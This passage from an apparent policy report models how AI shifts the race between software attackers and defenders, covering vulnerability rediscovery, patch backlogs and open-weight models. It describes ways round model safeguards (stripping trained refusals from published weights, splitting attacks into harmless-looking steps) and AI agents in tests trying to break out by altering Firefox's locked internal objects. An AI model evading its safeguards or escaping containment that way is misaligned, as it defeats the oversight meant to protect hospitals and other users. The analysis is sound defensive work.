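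Both results hold because faster search helps the attacker get the flaw more often but also helps the defender find it sooner. At the original speed, the attacker gets the flaw in 43% of races and then keeps it for an average of 10.5 months, mostly because the defender takes so long to notice it. At the higher speed, the attacker gets it in 85% of races but keeps it for an average of only 2.7 months. Across all races, the average time the attacker holds the flaw is 1/*d* + *L* − (1 − *P*)/*a*. The first two terms are how long the flaw stays open, and the last is how much of that time passes before the attacker finds it. This gives 13 − 8.5 = 4.5 months at the original speed and 4 − 1.7 = 2.3 months at the higher speed.

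Which result matters more depends on the attack. An extortion gang may need only one night inside a hospital's network, so the hospital should care mostly about whether the gang ever learns of the flaw. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for years loses a great deal when the ministry discovers flaws sooner.

Speeding up search further can eventually hurt the defender. If both searches become a hundred times faster and the patch delay stays at three months, the attacker's average holding time rises again, to 2.9 months, because both sides find the flaw almost at once and the attacker can use it until the fix is in place. With these numbers, the average is lowest when AI speeds up search about six or seven times.

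The formula overstates defenders' chances in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from the fix. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* points out that attackers can study a published patch to work out what it repairs, and anyone who hasn't installed it becomes vulnerable immediately. Suppose AI doesn't speed up the original search, but the fix comes out soon after the defender's discovery and raises the attacker's rate from 0.05 to 0.5 until the defender installs it. The chance of safety is then 67% × 22%, or 15% again. An AI model that is good only at turning patches into exploits could do as much harm as one that finds flaws ten times faster. The harm therefore depends heavily on how long defenders take to install patches, and measured delays vary a lot by type of system.

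### Whether flaws run out

Defenders win at the bottom of the ten-flaw table because the program has only ten flaws. If real programs contain so many flaws that finding one does not noticeably reduce the number left, both sides could stay near the top of the table for decades.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a public index of vulnerabilities from 2003 to look for signs that flaws run out. If they do, researchers should find fewer and fewer in a given version of a program as it ages. None of the four programs he followed (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0) showed a clear decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, only those from 1999 showed a significant decline. These results don't show that the supply is endless, because the data were noisy and the two larger samples had just over a hundred flaws each, so he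 could easily have missed a slow decline.

Rescorla also asked when a researcher who finds a flaw should report it. Reporting leads to a patch, which tells every attacker about the flaw, and the attacks on people who haven't installed the patch cost *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw may do no harm at all. But if an attacker finds it, there will be secret attacks costing *C*priv before it becomes public, and then the public attacks as well. If *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently, reporting it lowers the expected cost of break-ins only when

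*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If *p* is 10%, the secret attacks must cost more than nine times as much as the public ones for reporting to reduce the total cost. Rescorla thought *p* was probably low, and concluded there was little reason to believe that finding flaws reduced the cost of break-ins.

Thor Lancelot Simon immediately objected to that conclusion on a mailing list, saying that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often this happened was an open question that had not been studied enough.

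*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a stockpile of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The RAND slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* give the average life of a zero-day and its exploit as 6.9 years.

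Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They found that 12.7% had more than one independent discoverer, and the rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. Their first version gave higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15% to 20%. They lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates after discovering that many of the Chrome "duplicates" came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of just under 8%.

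The two 2017 estimates conflict less than they appear to, because RAND measured how often outsiders found flaws that someone was keeping secret, while Herr and colleagues measured how often two people reported the same flaw. People who hunt for rewards tend to look in similar places, and for Chrome and Android over 60% of repeat discoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. A stockpile may also contain the flaws that are hardest to find. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports a similar contrast from a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, in which attackers and defenders found the same bugs 9% of the time in young software and 0.8% in mature products.

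Rescorla's condition requires secret attacks to do over 16 times as much damage as public ones under RAND's one-year figure, about 7 times as much under the 12.7% figure, and 1.5 times as much under RAND's 14-year figure. So reporting flaws in an important program that people will run for many years can make sense even at 2017 rates.

In the ten-flaw model, the rate of rediscovery is the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender also finds, which is *D*/*N*. If that share is a few per cent, human searchers have covered very little of the code. Most software before 2026 would then be near the top of the table, where better tools for both sides help the attacker. Chauvin calls this sparse sampling, and thinks that AI is moving the search towards dense sampling, in which defenders cover most of the code.

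Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code that its users examined. He argues that severe flaws are often easy to spot once someone reads the right code, and that nobody had previously checked most of the examined code for vulnerabilities. If he is right, code that a strong model has reviewed is already past the peak in the table. But this is one person's estimate, and later models may find kinds of flaws that nobody is counting yet. He is least sure about weaknesses in the design of encryption protocols.

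### When both sides search with the same model

The rediscovery figures describe people with different skills and habits. An attacker and a defender who examine the same code with the same AI model will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that more overlap of this kind favours the defender. If the code has ten flaws and each side finds five, independent searches leave the attacker with an average of 2.5 zero-days. With a shared model, the attacker keeps one if four of their finds overlap and none if all five do.

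This is a real argument for open release, since a defender with the attacker's own tool can find much of what the attacker will find. It also overturns Rescorla's pessimism about reporting flaws. If the chance of rediscovery rises to 90%, reporting is worthwhile whenever secret attacks do more than about a ninth as much damage as public ones.

Attackers and defenders who use the same tool are unlikely to find exactly the same bugs. Attackers who use fuzzers, which are programs that bombard software with random input until it fails, already try to find bugs that defenders have missed. Chauvin notes that public reports show which parts of some projects the fuzzers don't reach, and that attackers concentrate on those parts. They could do something similar with an AI model by running it for longer on neglected code, or by modifying a downloaded copy.

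Overlap also doesn't shorten the patch delay. When both sides find the same flaw in the same week, it counts as fixed in the ten-flaw model, but the attacker can keep using it until users install the fix. The shared tool then turns secret flaws into flaws that both sides know about and most users haven't fixed. This helps a company that can patch within days much more than a hospital with equipment it can't update without the manufacturer.

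Not everyone who finds a flaw wants it fixed, either. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models states that can either tell the software's maker about a flaw or save it for an attack. It predicts that at least one state will have a reason to attack rather than secure its own systems. These models should therefore count a search as defensive effort only if its results reach the maker.

### Code that has not shipped yet

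Defenders struggle to fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them mostly because the software is already on other people's machines. Patch delays hardly matter before release, when no one else has installed the software. If the code is private, attackers can't search it either. Chauvin expects AI to help defenders more once developers use it before release, so that new code ships with few vulnerabilities.

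In the earlier illustration, suppose the developer scans its private code for one month before release. At the original rate of 0.10 a month, it has about a 10% chance of finding a given flaw. At ten times that rate, the chance rises to 63%. Any flaw it misses enters the race described above.

| | Original speed | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| The developer finds the flaw before release | 10% | 63% |
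| The defender is safe, without the month of scanning | 57% | 15% |
| The defender is safe, with the month of scanning | 61% | 69% |

With the extra month, making both searches ten times faster slightly helps the defender, even though the patch delay after release is still three months. The result depends on how hard the flaw is to find and how long the developer is willing to wait, but for new private code, a faster search helps the developer before anyone else.

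Old code doesn't get this benefit, and neither do open-source projects that publish each change as they make it. Developers must also act on what the model finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defence wins in the long run only if defenders find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones.

### An attacker who adapts

The discussion so far has assumed that the attacker searches for flaws without responding to the defender's choices. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker who studies the defence and invests in getting round it. This attacker works on avoiding detection if the defender is good at detecting intruders, and floods the defender with false alerts if the defender is good at sorting through them.

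Bono assumes that one attacker and one defender each choose how much to invest in AI, and that AI helps the attacker in two ways. It makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does, and it makes each unit of the defender's AI less effective. He calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. The probability of a break-in is

*q* = *q*₀*h* / [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *E*)]

where *q*₀ is the probability without any AI, *h* is how many times stronger the attacker's AI makes its attacks, and *E* is the strength of the defender's AI after the discount.

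Suppose *q*₀ is 20%. If only the defender invests, and *E* is 3, the probability falls to about 6%. If the attacker then invests too, doubling the strength of its attacks and halving *E*, the probability rises to 17%. If the attacker invested and the defender had no AI, it would be 33%. These values are invented, but they show that defence can remain worthwhile while the attacker erodes it. They also show why Bono expects defence to provoke attackers, since an attacker gains more from undermining the defender's AI when more of it is deployed.

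His main result concerns organisations with many points of attack, or surfaces, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. The "arms race ratio" *R* compares the effect of one more unit of the attacker's AI with the effect of one more unit of the defender's. A value below 1 favours the defender. Before either side has invested, and when a fixed team of analysts has to divide its attention among *n* surfaces, the ratio is

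*R* = *αn* / (*δs*[1 + *γ*(*n* − 1)])

Here *α* is how much the first unit of AI strengthens attacks, *δ* is how effective the defender's AI is at the start, and *s* is how many security signals the defender can process. The most important term is *γ*, the correlation between signals, which measures how much a warning on one surface improves detection on the others. For example, a security team might notice a strange login to an employee's email and link it to an unfamiliar program on her laptop. *γ* does not measure whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws.

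The table assumes that *α*/(*δs*) is 0.5, so that the defender has the advantage on a single surface.

| Surfaces | *γ* = 0 | *γ* = 0.1 | *γ* = 0.5 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The attacker gains a large advantage as the organisation grows if the defender can't connect its signals, but size makes no difference if every warning helps protect the whole organisation.

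Much of this follows from the assumption that attention is fixed. If automated monitoring keeps up with each new surface, which Bono also allows for, adding surfaces no longer favours the attacker, even when *γ* is zero. He treats *γ* as given and leaves out the cost of raising it. The ratio in the table applies only at the start, and it moves in the attacker's favour as the defender invests more. So the model is more useful for deciding where defenders should spend their money than for predicting who will win.

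Bono also expects defenders to spend too much on private protection, which partly sends attackers elsewhere, and too little on sharing warnings. Some attack patterns are visible only to someone who can compare many organisations, but each organisation can benefit from others' warnings without sharing its own. He bases this prediction on ordinary reasoning about public goods, not on a model with many defenders.

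Defenders could use AI agents to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before anyone else does. Bono argues that this would reduce the attacker's advantage but not remove it. Attackers can change their methods immediately, whereas defenders have many attack surfaces to protect and have to turn each finding into a change that won't interrupt service or break other software. This part of his case also rests on argument and isn't derived from the equations.

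Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leads to the opposite conclusion, because a defender who finds all ten flaws leaves the attacker none to exploit. The disagreement is largely about whether the number of weaknesses is limited. A program has a limited number of coding errors, and a thorough search could find most of them. But attackers can also get into a company through stolen passwords, careless suppliers and staff who open the wrong attachment, and those don't run out. So self-attack is more likely to succeed for a small, well-maintained program than for an entire hospital network.

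### Which old advantages AI strengthens

Lohn collected nine reasons scholars have given for why defenders have the advantage and nine for why attackers do. He found the subject too varied for a single answer about AI. The table lists some of these reasons. The right-hand column is this report's interpretation of the other evidence in this section and of the 2026 tests, not Lohn's.

| Reason | Who benefits | Likely effect of AI |
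|---|---|---|
| Defenders determine the digital terrain | Defenders | Stronger, because they can scan and repair code before release |
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defenders | Stronger, if they connect their signals |
| Attack takes time | Defenders | Weaker, because agents can work through many steps in hours |
| Attackers need only one success | Attackers | Stronger, because failed attempts become cheap |
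| Attackers choose whom to strike | Attackers | Stronger, because small targets become worth the effort |
| Defence requires reliability | Attackers | About the same, but it matters more when attacks speed up |

Attackers need only one success, which gives them a large advantage even in the slow version of the race. If a program has ten independent flaws, and the defender has a 57% chance of closing each one in time, the chance of closing all ten is below 1%. AI also makes it easy to repeat an attack many times. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would, on average, break into ten clinics if it tried 10,000.

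Small organisations used to have some protection because skilled attackers were short of time. Chauvin notes that about 4,000 vulnerabilities were rated "critical" in 2025, while the American cybersecurity agency CISA added only about 240 to its list of those known to be exploited. He assumes that critical flaws are generally usable, and so attributes the gap mostly to attackers' lack of time. AI that writes exploits could close much of that gap. It would also help defenders decide what to fix first, but he expects it to strongly favour attackers overall.

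Defenders need reliability more than attackers do, and AI can't easily change that. A criminal loses little if an exploit crashes the target, but a hospital that installs a faulty patch may lose the use of the computers on its wards. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled machines around the world, and incidents like that give administrators good reason to test patches before installing them. If that testing still takes a month, defenders may save little time by having an AI model write the patch in a minute.

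### Whether defenders need AI that can attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) starts from the same economics. It considers a criminal who wants to maximise total profit from many victims and is limited mainly by labour. AI agents remove that limit, and they don't need to be expert hackers because a low success rate is enough. The paper concludes that attacks by AI agents are inevitable and that defenders have to know in advance how they will work.

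They don't expect safeguards to prevent this. Filtering dangerous examples out of the training data doesn't remove the model's general ability to reason about code, and filters that check one answer at a time can miss an attack split into many harmless-looking steps. Trained refusals and access controls fail once someone publishes or steals the weights.

They propose three responses:

- build tests that cover an attack from beginning to end;
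- train agents on realistic hacking tasks, where success is easy to measure, because most agents at the time only followed workflows that people had designed;
- keep the strongest agents inside isolated, audited test networks, and use what they find to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws.

Developers have since carried out part of this programme. The paper, which appeared in February, suggested that agents might not routinely find new zero-days, but by September OpenAI had a model that did. Defenders' need for strong AI is now fairly easy to accept, since a hospital can't count on criminals to report the flaws they find in its systems.

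Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping the same capability away from attackers would be even harder than training expert agents, and they suggest limiting the deepest attack capabilities to authorised users. But they have just argued that such access controls fail when models leak or when others reproduce them. If they are right, criminals could also obtain the better hacking agents that were built to stop them.

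Their best reply is that attackers will develop such agents anyway, so abstaining would leave only the defenders without them. The strength of this reply depends on how soon attackers could develop them. If they need a month, the defenders' programme adds little risk, but if they need two years, a leak in the first month would do great damage. Repair agents would also help attackers, because each patch they publish makes the flaw easier to locate on any machine that hasn't installed it.

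None of this requires developers to publish the weights of a hacking model. Zhuo and colleagues want to restrict the strongest agents and release only those that repair vulnerabilities. Their argument therefore supports giving defenders strong models but offers hardly any support for letting everyone download them.

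## Why fixes arrive late and who stays exposed

A strong model protects a hospital only if someone turns the model's findings into fixes and someone installs them. This work, which "The race between attacker and defender" treated as a single patch delay, is in practice a series of jobs that fall to different people, and AI speeds up some of them much more than others.

### From discovery to installation

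Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs in billions of devices. It then built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers and apps check to confirm that a website is genuine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a criminal could have used it to host a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The library now has a patch, but wolfSSL is a component of other companies' products. Each manufacturer has to build the corrected version into its own software, and the owner of each device then has to install the update.

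A flaw usually goes through six steps between discovery and safety.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What the step still waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the flaw is real and serious | Test cases and trial exploits | An expert's judgement |
| Report it privately to the maintainers | Drafting the report | A maintainer with time to read it |
| Write the fix | Drafting the patch | Somebody with authority to approve it |
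| Test the fix | Writing and running tests | Trials on old or unusual equipment |
| Ship it | Release notes and routine checks | Release dates, and makers of products that contain the code |
| Install it | Finding the machines that need it | Staff, budgets and maintenance windows |

Patches still depend on people, even when AI drafts them. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product for businesses, suggests a fix for each flaw it finds, but a person has to review and approve every patch, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Review is needed because a patch that closes a hole can also change how a program reads files or stop it working with older versions. An engineer can think through one such change in a morning, but cannot get through a hundred in that time.

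### What it costs to fix a flaw

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, try to put costs on this work. "Bugonomics" is their name for the study of how the value of a vulnerability changes when finding it, proving it or fixing it becomes cheaper. They divide a defender's costs into five parts:

- *C*G, generating candidate reports, which are only suspicions that a flaw exists;
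- *C*V, reproducing the candidates and discarding false or duplicate ones;
- *C*I, working out how much harm a real flaw could do;
- *C*R, preparing a patch, tests and an explanation for the reviewer;
- *C*T, prioritising, disclosing, reviewing and shipping the fix.

If a search produces *N* candidates and a share *π* of them are real, each accepted fix costs

(*C*G + *C*V + *C*R + *C*T) / (*N* × *π*)

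Defenders have more work to do when they need proof of harm to decide what to fix first. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has mainly made flaws easier to find, so the limit on security has moved from finding flaws to checking them, repairing them and releasing the fixes.

Their best evidence comes from Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 of the browser's files over two weeks, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, its maker. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, so its engineers had to read about five reports for each real one. Searching was cheap in another Anthropic campaign, where a thousand runs of Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. Before anyone checked them, that is under $833 per finding if there were 24, or under $417 if there were 48.

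To illustrate the effect of cheaper search, suppose a search the size of the Firefox one costs $10,000. Suppose also that an expert paid $150 an hour spends one hour checking each report and ten hours repairing each real flaw.

| | Reports | Search | Checking | Repair | Cost per fixed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 112 | $10,000 | $16,800 | $33,000 | $2,718 |
| Search becomes free | 112 | $0 | $16,800 | $33,000 | $2,264 |
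| Search becomes free but half as accurate | 224 | $0 | $33,600 | $33,000 | $3,027 |

Free search reduces the cost of a fix by only 17%. If the free tool also produces twice as many reports for the same 22 flaws, each fix costs more than before. A downloadable model with no license fee could therefore cost more to use than a better hosted one if it produces enough false reports.

The Firefox figures don't prove that repair is the limiting step. The hours Mozilla spent and the campaign's computing bill aren't public, so Pesoli and colleagues can show only that checking could plausibly cost as much as searching. They also point out that companies publicise their successes and tend to keep quiet about failed searches. Their cost estimate stops when the maker ships the fix, so it leaves out what a clinic spends to install it.

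### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Project Glasswing allows a better test because it has produced far more findings. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and Openwall (2026) recorded the May count. All numbers in this table are Anthropic's own.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
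| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. Over 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number waiting for one tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws during that period. At that rate, they would need nearly four more years to deal with the flaws already reported. This estimate probably overstates the problem, since Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes, many of the reports are recent, and some describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably leave unfixed.

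Reports are also delayed before they reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009 of them to be real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this review. Anthropic attributes the gap partly to a lack of capacity. It sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check.

Anthropic lists individual findings in a separate ledger. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found only 217 of them marked as fixed, about a third of the number on Anthropic's dashboard (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The ledger had gained just 15 fixes since early September, while the dashboard's count had risen from 421 patches (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) to 629. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and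 in large batches, which may explain part of the difference. On either count, most of the reported flaws have no known fix.

VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (known as CVEs) to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using only two of them. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have got to them first, but the count can't show which.

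Glasswing's partners search their own systems, and their results are larger and harder to check. They found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's open-source scanning added 5,500 by October, and over 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the partner data came from 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had come out so far. That is about seven patches for every hundred flaws, although one patch can fix several. Anthropic expects the true number of vulnerabilities to be at least five times higher.

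These partner figures come from Anthropic's own survey. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained about this kind of evidence in June. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost nothing had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to give details was a big problem.

### The people who receive the reports

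Many open-source projects depend on volunteers. When a plausible report arrives, a volunteer has to work out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, which versions have the flaw, and whether the proposed fix will break anything. A false report can take almost as long as a real one. In the cost example above, checking and repair take 332 hours, or 33 weeks for a volunteer with ten hours a week. With the less accurate tool, they take 44 weeks.

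Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

Maintainers also dispute some of the model's findings and severity ratings. The security firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. But according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. A reviewer may call a bug real because the program crashes, while the maintainer knows that no attacker could trigger the crash. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

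Reporting a long list of flaws creates a small externality, because the finder gets credit for the discoveries while leaving the work to the maintainer. Pesoli and colleagues want the finder to do more of that work by confirming each flaw and drafting a patch before reporting it. They would judge a campaign by the number of accepted fixes per hour of a maintainer's time rather than by the number of reports.

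More checking also leaves flaws open for longer while they wait in a queue. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects. VulnCheck objects that it shifts the checking onto maintainers. A large project with paid staff may still be better off with an early unchecked report, while a lone volunteer is more likely to need one with a tested patch.

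Funding would help, depending on what it pays for. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic has put $35 million of credits for its own models towards organisations that help maintainers secure their projects. Credits make drafting and testing fixes cheaper, but they don't pay volunteers to take time off work to review them.

### How long attackers take

Once a flaw becomes public, users need to patch it before attackers exploit it. Pesoli and colleagues cite a VulnCheck study of 884 vulnerabilities that attackers were first known to have used in 2025. For 29% of them, attacks began on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue. Fast patching does little against those attacks, but it could have stopped many of the rest.

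VulnCheck found that by the end of 2025, attackers had used only about 1% of the flaws published that year, even though exploit code existed for more than 10,000 of them. A small security team can therefore safely postpone most updates if it picks the right ones to install. AI is making that choice harder because people now publish a lot of AI-written exploit code, which confuses attempts to judge the risk.

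There is less data on defenders. In May, Anthropic reported that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. But that average presumably includes only bugs that had been fixed, and maintainers had by then patched 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them, so the slower fixes were not yet counted. As for installing patches, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2025 British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Some of those businesses may not follow their policy, and some without one may patch quickly.

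WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, shows how much damage slow patching can cause. Microsoft released the patch about two months before the 2017 attack and about a month before working exploit code became public. The attack still hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses, while victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom.

If attackers can turn a published patch into an attack before an organisation installs it, the organisation is exposed from then until it installs the patch.

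| The organisation installs after | Days exposed if attackers need 30 days | Days exposed if attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 2 |
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 60 days | 30 | 59 |

The slowest organisation was already exposed. The one that installs fixes within two weeks, which most of the surveyed British businesses had no policy of doing, goes from full protection to nearly two weeks of exposure without changing anything. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* therefore argues that it won't be enough for weak organisations to catch up with today's good practice.

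### Targets that were not worth attacking

The shortage of skilled attackers has so far protected many organisations with weak defences. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* explains that cheaper labour removes this protection because an attack is worthwhile only if its expected return exceeds its cost.

Suppose an attack on a clinic has a 1% chance of success. If each attempt takes $5,000 worth of a skilled person's time, the ransom has to exceed $500,000 for the attack to be profitable, and a small clinic doesn't have that much. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run against AISI's hardened network cost $168. At that cost per attempt, the ransom only has to exceed $16,800.

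This comparison understates the attacker's costs. It leaves out the work of negotiating and laundering the ransom, and AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI's customers face. Still, the clinic would be worth attacking even if the attacker's costs were several times higher.

Besides making labour cheaper, AI will let people who couldn't previously hack at all try to do so. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, adds that doctors and engineers learn professional ethics during their long training, whereas people who get the ability from a machine may never have learned them. Culprits may also become harder to identify, because investigators often rely on reused code and working hours, and an AI agent can write new code at any time of day.

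Criminals may avoid causing too much damage because they don't want governments to come after them, but this restraint is harder to maintain with more attackers, and attackers can't always predict how much damage they will cause. The group that US authorities blamed for the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

Organisations with poor defences are also slow to improve them, even when they know about the problem. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, learned in March 2017 of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, the open-source software behind some of its web applications. Staff started patching immediately and finished within days, but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended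 automated patching and an accurate list of the company's systems, but Equifax had done neither in time.

Equifax already knew about the flaw, so a better model for finding flaws would not have helped much. It needed a list of its own computers and someone with the authority to make the changes. An AI agent could help compile the list if the company gave it access to the old systems.

The forecast of many more attacks on small organisations is plausible, but the paper has no count of attacks that happened because AI made them cheaper. Patching would stop only some attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with exploited vulnerabilities and 22% with stolen or abused credentials. Only 40% of the businesses in the British survey had adopted two-factor authentication, a cheap defence against stolen passwords.

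### Where repairs have become faster

Despite the backlog in open-source software, some developers can fix flaws in large numbers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, 180 of them high-severity. It fixed 423 in April 2026 alone, counting flaws from all sources. It could do so because it connected the model to systems it already had for generating tests, removing duplicates, checking patches and releasing them.

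Other companies have also sped up. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, had been searching open-source code for months, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to businesses fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2,100 may well have been easier flaws on average. But a weaker model evidently leads to more repairs when its users can approve the changes themselves.

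Redesigning software can also remove whole groups of flaws at once, without anyone having to find and fix each one. Mozilla had previously locked some of Firefox's privileged internal objects so that other code could not alter them. When its engineers read the AI agents' logs, they found repeated attempts to break out by altering these objects, and the lock had stopped them.

Memory-safe programming languages could have a similar effect on a larger scale. They prevent a program from reading or writing outside the memory it is supposed to use, and errors of that kind make up most of the flaws Anthropic has publicly named. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests using models to rewrite old code in these languages but reports no results. Rewriting could introduce new logic errors, and users would still have to switch to the new program.

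Automatic updates take care of the last step, installing the fix. Browsers normally update themselves, so Mozilla's fixes can reach most users without any work on their part. A company that runs its software on its own servers can protect all its customers with a single change. But hospitals have more reason to be careful about automatic updates after the CrowdStrike failure.

When software makers fix flaws faster, users also have more updates to install. Epoch AI studied a spike in disclosed vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, and attributes at least some of it to flaws becoming easier to find. Each batch of fixes benefits a customer with automated testing, but it may only lengthen the queue of updates at a hospital with two technicians.

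### When equal access protects people unequally

Suppose a cloud company and a clinic get the same AI model on the same day, and it cuts the time each needs to find flaws from 90 days to 9. The company can repair the flaws and install the fix in three days, so its total time falls from 93 days to 12. The clinic depends on an outside supplier and a part-time technician, so the same work takes 60 days and its total falls only from 150 days to 69. Both are better off, but the clinic used to take less than twice as long as the company and now takes almost six times as long.

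This kind of gap appears whenever most of an organisation's delay comes after discovery and the model can't shorten it. Owning the code matters a great deal, because an organisation that has bought its software usually can't change it. Spare staff, test equipment and the authority to interrupt a service also matter a great deal.

The clinic can end up less safe than it was before anyone had the model, even though it has the same tool as everyone else. This happens if the model reduces the attackers' time and costs by more than it reduces the clinic's delay.

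Equal access to the model protects people more equally when someone else makes and installs the fixes for them. A clinic whose records system runs on the supplier's servers gets a fix as soon as the supplier applies it, without needing the model or a technician. It also needs neither for flaws that the supplier removes before selling the software. The supplier's access to the model therefore matters much more to such a clinic than its own access does.

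## What changes when a model's weights are published

A clinic that relies on a software supplier for its security will probably never download an AI model, but the people who attack it might. A downloaded model lacks most of the protections that surround a hosted one.

### Which safeguards survive publication

A developer can build safeguards into a model through training or run them on the servers that provide the model to users. Publishing the weights makes the server safeguards ineffective, because people can run their own copies without contacting the developer. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists limits on the rate of requests, access controls and monitoring among the measures that stop working. Users can also disable watermarks, the hidden marks that show a model produced a text, which makes it harder for investigators to trace an attack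 to a particular model.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | Developer's service | No longer apply |
| Monitoring and classifiers | Developer's service | Run only if the user wants them |
| Repairs to a weak safeguard | Developer's service | Reach only users who choose the new version |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Come with the download, but users can remove them |
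| Gaps left by filtering the training data | The weights | Remain until somebody fills them |

People who have a model's weights can often reverse its trained refusals easily, according to AISI's July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An attacker can also use a model that someone else has already altered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards.

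Some published models refuse very little. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally turned down a task in AISI's tests, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works without its source code), but its refusals hardly slowed the testers. Attackers can get past a hosted model's refusals too, but the provider can still close their accounts.

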